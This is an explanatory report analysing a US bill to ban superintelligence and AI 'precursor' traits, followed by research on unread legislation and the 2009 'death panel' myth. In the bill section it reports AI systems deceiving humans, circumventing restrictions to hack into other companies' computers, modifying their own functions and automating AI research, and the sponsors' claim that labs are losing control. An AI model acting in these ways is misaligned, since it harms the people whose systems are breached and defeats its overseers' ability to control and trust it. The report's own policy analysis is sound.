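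The press release described the bill more accurately than the summary did, both on the threshold for superintelligence and on banning systems for having dangerous abilities, though nobody could have known this on 3 September.

### What the bill would ban

All three September reports describe superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability. If they are right, the claim that the bill treats human-level AI as superintelligence was true of the summary but is false of S. 5493. None of the reports mentions whether a system would have to exceed the ability of a typical adult or that of specialists. A model can outperform a typical adult in most subjects and still do worse than specialists in nearly all of them.

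The precursor traits reach further than the definition of superintelligence. Reason quotes the bill as defining a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Reason and Roll Call together identify five:

1. "The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
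2. Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
3. Helping with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
4. Deceiving humans
5. Modifying its own functions

Stan described the last of these as "a warning sign to watch for", citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary. A reader would conclude that officials would monitor such systems. But according to Roll Call, Casar drew reporters' attention to the bill's ban on them, and Reason also described the clause as a ban. Under a ban, a company whose model could rewrite its own functions would be committing a crime rather than facing extra scrutiny.

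The bill would separately pause all work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same level, which is a tenth of California's threshold. If that much computing power cost $10 million, the pause could affect many startups. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and approval for each public deployment.

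Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI was accurate, since most AI systems use far less computing power than the bill's threshold. He also said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The precursor list could make some of those harder, because a model good at designing drugs may also be good at designing poisons, and the news accounts mention no minimum size for the systems the list covers.

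For three years, opponents had wrongly accused earlier proposals of requiring licences for AI models and jailing developers for honest mistakes. S. 5493 would require charters and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, so opponents could object to it without exaggerating its contents.

### Whether the bill would criminalise today's AI

Reason made its strongest accusation on 19 November in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The article starts from the trait concerning AI research, then quotes the sponsors' September press release, which claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Since one trait is enough for the bill to cover a system, Reason concluded that by the sponsors' own description the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories are building now.

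The quotations do show what the sponsors think of current models. They would carry little weight in court, where a judge would look at the wording of the clause and at what a particular system can do. Separate evidence about the systems comes from their developers. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

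METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the acceleration at Anthropic in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the gain was probably due to AI doing AI research.

If AI accounted for half of the speedup, the lowest share that "most" allows, progress without its help would have run at 1.5 times the old pace. AI raised that to 2, making progress a third faster. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 13%. A judge might consider a third "greatly" faster, but probably not 13%. Anthropic's own language points to the higher end. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as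 quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thought the company had already crossed that threshold. A company that had officially announced a dramatic acceleration could hardly argue in court that the acceleration was not great.

Reason thought it could avoid this question because no adverb modifies "automate", so a system that automates research would be illegal however little it speeds up that research.

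The weakest step in Reason's article is its reading of "automate" to include automating any part of the work. On that reading, the words "or greatly accelerate" would add almost nothing, since an AI system that greatly speeds up research nearly always does so by taking over some of it. Courts try to interpret a law so that every phrase adds something to its meaning. On that approach, "automate" means taking over the whole process, and "greatly accelerate" covers systems that do less. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 30 November explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. No current system would then have automated the process, and the case would again depend on "greatly". However, the institute also ordinarily uses "AI R&D automation" for partial delegation, so Reason's reading is also natural.

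The bill's defenders have a better argument based on the rest of its text. S. 5493 sets up a department, a charter system and an approval process for advanced AI, which would have little to regulate for years if the precursor clause already outlawed every leading model. A court that considered the law as a whole, as the Supreme Court did in *King v. Burwell*, might read the traits narrowly so that some advanced systems could get a charter. But even under a broad reading, companies could train capable models and remove the forbidden traits first, which would leave the department something to regulate. The sponsors' summary, which has the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", suggests they had something like this in mind.

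Reason could have said more about the other traits. In their 3 September release, the sponsors wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. A company that has admitted such an incident can hardly deny that the model involved was capable of it. Neither the hacking trait nor the deception trait depends on what "automate" means.

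The claim that S. 5493 would outlaw the strongest current models is therefore a strong but disputed reading. The wider claim in Reason's headline, that the bill would criminalise "today's AI", is false if the phrase means AI in general, because spam filters and programs that read X-rays have none of the reported traits.

The word "criminalize" is fair for the systems that the clause does cover. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who knew that a model might have a forbidden trait and released it without checking could be guilty without intending to break the law. The ban on possession could also apply outside the laboratories, for example to a university that had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

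Casar said two months before the article that the bill would not pause all AI, which answers the wide version of the claim but not the narrow one. The sponsors may not regard the narrow version as a criticism. Sanders introduced the idea by arguing that the companies were already losing control of their products, and said on 23 September that it would be irresponsible to let them make those products "even more advanced". Someone who believes that may want the clause to cover current models. If the sponsors do, they should say so plainly, because a voter who has heard only that the bill bans superintelligence will assume that it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

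### Casar's narrower ban

In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, to apply until there was "better control on the situation". He called it an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans.

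Reason reported that Casar pointed to S. 5493 when asked how such a ban would work. But the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest thing to a definition is the precursor trait on AI research.

What the skinny bill covers would depend almost entirely on its choice of definition. If Casar reuses the words "automate or greatly accelerate", the bill could reach Anthropic and OpenAI on its first day, and the argument over S. 5493 would start again. If he adopts the AI Security Institute's definition, full automation with no human intervention, the bill would cover no system in use today. A laboratory could then comply by having one person approve each step, however fast the research was moving. Drafters could look for a definition in between, such as a limit on the share of research that AI may do without review, but someone would have to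 measure that share, and Anthropic's 26% is the company's own figure.

Until the skinny bill has a text, nobody can say whether it would shut down the leading laboratories or leave them alone. Opponents and supporters could ask Casar which of these definitions he intends, and that would be more useful than the guessing in September.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the three proposals. The Associated Press had described the superintelligence ban as unlikely to pass from the start. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers and could change any clause.

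## What research on legislatures says about unread bills and false claims

Members of Congress often vote on bills they have not read, but Marjorie Taylor Greene was unusual in admitting that she had missed a clause in a bill she voted for. Most research on unread bills and on false claims about bills covers subjects other than AI, especially health care.

### How legislators learn what is in a bill

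Negotiators filed the final text of the 2009 US economic stimulus, about 175,000 words, at around 10:30 pm on 12 February. Debate began 13 hours later, and the House passed the bill by 3 pm on 13 February with 246 votes in favour. In *Information Control*, a doctoral study of how leaders run the House of Representatives, Curry (2011) calculated that reading the text once would take about 14.5 hours.

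Curry interviewed 30 members and staff and collected data on 275 important House bills from 2001 to 2008. House rules require three legislative days between a committee's report on a bill and the debate, but leaders often waive this requirement. Bills on the Speaker's priority subjects were available for 127 hours on average, compared with 228 hours for other bills. One 100-page bill on energy taxes was available for two minutes. Leaders also used a procedural vote to rewrite about 35% of the priority bills just before debate, compared with 20% of the others.

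Members therefore depend on summaries from their party. "We often cherry pick the information," a leadership staffer told Curry. Members disagreed about whether these summaries were adequate or slanted. The summaries were least useful to members from closely contested districts, who were most at risk if a bill contained an embarrassing clause.

More time would only partly solve the problem. The same staffer said that five lines amending part of the legal code mean little to anyone except the committee staff who wrote them. In a later Scholars Strategy Network brief, *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need*, Curry argues that reading a bill is "far from enough" without the expertise to see what it would do.

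Lobbyists supply some of that expertise. Curry draws on Hall and Deardorff's 2006 theory of lobbying as a subsidy, in which interest groups give analysis to legislators who already share their goals but lack the staff to produce it. On this view, Andreessen Horowitz's long reply on SB 1047 would have been most useful to legislators who already had doubts about the bill. Curry also found that leaders were more likely to restrict access to bills that could attract heavy lobbying, which suggests they worried about what outside experts would find.

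A bill's wording can hardly have decided the votes of members who had not read it. But leaders would have little reason to hide the wording if nobody would react to it. Curry's data cannot show how members would have voted with more time. The stimulus, for example, passed almost entirely on party lines and might have done so even if members had had a month to read it.

### The clause behind the "death panel"

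The famous false claim that the 2009 health care bill would create "death panels" grew out of a real clause. Section 1233, in the 15 July print by the U.S. House of Representatives (2009), would have made Medicare, the federal insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pay for consultations about end-of-life care. A 1990 law already required hospitals and other providers to record patients' living wills but did not pay doctors to discuss them, according to KFF Health News' *What The House Health Bill Says About End-Of-Life Care*.

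On 16 July Betsy McCaughey, a former lieutenant governor of New York, said on the radio that Congress would "absolutely require" a session every five years to tell people on Medicare "how to end their life sooner". *Why the “Death Panel” Myth Wouldn’t Die* (Nyhan, 2010) traced the story to this interview. Much of what she said resembles something in the clause.

| McCaughey's claim | Nearest wording in section 1233 | Effect of that wording |
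|---|---|---|
| Patients must attend a session every five years | Medicare pays if the patient has had no consultation "within the last 5 years" | Limits how often Medicare pays |
| Patients must attend again after a cancer diagnosis | A consultation "may be conducted more frequently" if the patient's health changes significantly | Allows another paid session |
| The session tells patients how to decline food and water | A treatment order may cover "artificially administered nutrition and hydration" | Records whether the patient wants such treatment |

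The claim that the sessions were compulsory was false, because a rule about what Medicare pays for does not oblige any patient to use the service. The subsection on payment did not contain the word "voluntary", and adding it might have helped. The clause also listed topics that a consultation "shall include", which a hasty reader could mistake for a duty to hold one. Critics could more reasonably have said that the section encouraged treatment orders, because it added measures of the "creation of and adherence to" such orders to the data on doctors' quality.

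McCaughey cited a page number, as she had in 1994, when she wrote that she had read all 1,364 pages of President Clinton's health bill and that it would stop people from buying care outside the new system. Nyhan points out that the bill included a rule of construction that nothing in it prohibited "purchasing any health care services". Page references make a claim easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate.

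Two national radio hosts repeated the 2009 claim the day after McCaughey made it, and John Boehner, the House Republican leader, repeated it within a week. On 7 August Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote on Facebook that her parents or her baby with Down syndrome would have to face a "death panel". Her post did not mention any clause. By mid-August 86% of Americans had heard the claim. Of those, 30% believed it and 20% were unsure.

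Newspapers often called the "death panel" claim false but seldom explained why. *Sarah Palin's 2009 "death panel" claims* (Schafer, 2011) reports a study by Schafer and Regina Lawrence of more than 700 articles published over five weeks in the top 50 US newspapers. In about 40% of the articles, journalists said in their own words that the claim was false. Almost three-quarters of those articles gave no reason, so only about one in ten of all the articles both called the claim false and explained why.

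People who thought they understood the plan were not always better informed. Using a September 2009 poll, Nyhan estimated that a typical Republican who claimed to know a good amount about the plan had an 84% chance of believing that government panels would let patients die, compared with 73% for one who claimed to know little. Democrats who claimed to know more were less likely to believe it (15% compared with 36%).

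### What corrections did

*The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, by Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel, reports a March 2011 experiment that tested a correction on 948 people. Everyone read a mock news story about Palin's claim that the health care bill would create a "death panel". For a randomly chosen group, the story ended with a paragraph explaining that the bill covered voluntary counselling and created no such panel.

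The correction reduced belief in the false claim among politically knowledgeable people who disliked Palin, and among less knowledgeable people who liked her or felt neutral. It increased belief among knowledgeable people who liked her very much. The increase is a well-known example of a "backfire" effect, but it concerns a small group. Only 19% of the participants answered at least four of the five knowledge questions correctly, and the average rating of Palin was 35 out of 100. The researchers estimated the effect from a statistical model of the whole sample, so it is weak evidence that corrections usually strengthen false beliefs.

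Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, found that corrections worked at first and then wore off. In May 2010 he randomly assigned 1,596 people to read nothing, the rumour alone, or the rumour with one of three corrections. He then asked whether the new law required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with officials. Half of those who had read nothing rejected the rumour, compared with about 45% of those who read the rumour alone and 58% of those who also read a correction quoting a Republican senator.

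All three corrections worked about equally well in the full sample. Among people who passed two attention tests, the Republican's statement worked best, even with Democrats. Berinsky's explanation is that people find a denial more believable when it comes from someone whose party would gain from the rumour.

A week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive participants again. Among those who had read the Republican's correction, the share who rejected the rumour had fallen by about ten points, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 1,000 people, the effect of correction faded similarly after about a month. Berinsky suspects that repeating a rumour to deny it makes it more familiar, and that people later mistake familiarity for truth.

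### What happened to the clause

The revised health bill that the House passed by 220 votes to 215 on 7 November 2009 still included the payment for consultations, according to Compassion & Choices' *House Passes Bill With Advance Care Planning Provision* (2009). Democrats dropped the payment before the bill became law, and PBS's *Government Regulation Prompts New Look at Death Panel Debate* attributes this to the political damage from the rumour.

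In November 2010 the Medicare agency, CMS, issued a regulation that added voluntary end-of-life planning to patients' yearly check-ups. *Medicare Program; Amendment to Payment Policies Under the Physician Fee Schedule* (2011) withdrew the addition on 10 January 2011. California Healthline's *Obama Administration Reverses Regulation on End-of-Life Counseling* reported that officials said they reversed it because the draft published for comment had not included the provision. A disappointed supporter quoted in *CMS reverses plans for advance care planning* thought the White House feared another "firestorm" about death panels.

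Medicare began paying for these consultations on 1 January 2016, according to CMS's *Advance Care Planning* (2018). ABA Journal's *Congress and the administration are taking steps to help patients plan* reported a rate of about $86 for the first half hour in a doctor's office. The false claim did not stop the health bill, but it probably helped delay this modest payment by several years.

The health bill contained no death panels, but Democrats deleted the clause that had inspired the claim. Scott Wiener similarly removed the perjury penalty from SB 1047. Deleting the health bill's clause did not end the belief. In a July 2010 poll cited by Berinsky, four months after the bill became law, 33% of Americans still thought the death panel claim was true.

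### Whether a description changes support for a bill

A bill can be unpopular as a whole even when its parts are popular. A leadership staffer told Curry that Democratic leaders had reassured members about the health bill by showing them polls in which its individual benefits were popular. Such polls do not show that describing the bill differently would change anyone's mind, because a person can like one provision and still dislike the bill.

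Berinsky's first experiment is a better test because he randomly assigned what participants read. Among the 876 attentive participants, 51% of those who had read nothing supported the health reforms, compared with 42% of those who had read the rumour. But with five groups of about 175 people, a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Researchers would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of nine points.

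Corrections did not reliably restore support. Support partly recovered among people who read the neutral or Republican correction but was lowest among those who read a Democrat's. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, changes in opinion of the law mostly followed changes in belief. Among people who liked Palin, strong disapproval fell for the less knowledgeable and rose for the most knowledgeable.

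Ordinary polls suggest much larger effects. In 2009, 72% of people who did not believe the death panel claim supported President Obama's plan, compared with 20% of those who did. The claim did not necessarily cause this gap, because people who already disliked the plan were more likely to believe bad things about it. Nyhan also notes that overall support did not appear to change in the weeks when the claim was most prominent.

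The SB 1047 polls have a similar weakness, because they differed in sample and date as well as in wording. A pollster could isolate the effect of the wording by reading the Chamber of Commerce's description to a random half of one sample and AIPI's to the other half. With 500 people in each half, a gap of more than about six points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why famous disputes cannot give an error rate

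Schafer and Lawrence could report percentages because they coded a large body of articles. In the main checks of claims about AI bills, by contrast, Brookings chose which claims about SB 1047 to examine, and Pham and colleagues coded bills rather than what people said about them. Someone may have coded news stories, lobbying letters or social media posts about AI bills in a comparable way, but the people arguing over SB 1047 and the moratorium do not seem to have relied on such work.

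A collection of well-known disputes cannot fill this gap, because false claims are more likely than accurate ones to start a dispute. Suppose people make 1,000 claims about a bill and 100 are false. If half of the false claims and 5% of the accurate ones become famous, there will be 50 famous false claims and 45 famous accurate ones. Someone who studied only the famous claims would estimate an error rate of 53%, although the true rate is 10%.

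Comparisons between the two sides have the same problem. Opponents of a bill may have a larger number of well-known errors because they were less careful, because they made more statements, or because the bill's sponsor had staff to check their claims.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would first have to choose bills without knowing which ones became controversial. Curry took his bills from a weekly list of bills to watch, which a magazine's editors compiled before anyone knew the outcome. For AI, researchers could take every bill on MultiState's list that received a committee hearing. They would then collect the letters, press releases, news stories, advertisements and posts about each bill and draw a random sample of claims from them. If 20% of 400 sampled claims were false, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

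They should also report a second rate that weights each claim by the size of its audience, because a mistake may reach a dozen people in a letter to a committee or millions in an online advertisement.

One team would remove the speaker's name and restate each claim in neutral words, leaving out forecasts and value judgements. Two coders would then separately grade the claim against the version of the bill that was current when the claim was made, and they could also consult earlier versions. Coders might still guess the speaker's side, because complaints about a bill usually come from opponents, but they would not know whether the speaker was a professor or a lobbyist. Researchers could also recruit coders who disagreed about regulation and publish how often their grades matched.

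To find out whether accuracy affects amendments, the researchers would have to track every clause in a version of a bill, not just the claims about it. For each clause, they would record what people had publicly said about it and whether the next version changed it. Suppose legislators changed 60% of the clauses that drew accurate complaints, 30% of those that drew only false ones and 30% of those that nobody mentioned. This would suggest that only the accurate complaints had influence. The researchers would need the clauses that nobody mentioned to estimate how many would have changed anyway.

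Even that result could mislead, because powerful organisations can afford good lawyers, and legislators may respond to their power rather than their accuracy. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing requests from the same organisation, such as Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047, only some of which the legislature accepted. They would still miss what lobbyists and party leaders said in private, and Curry's interviews suggest that legislators learn much of what they know about a bill from those conversations.
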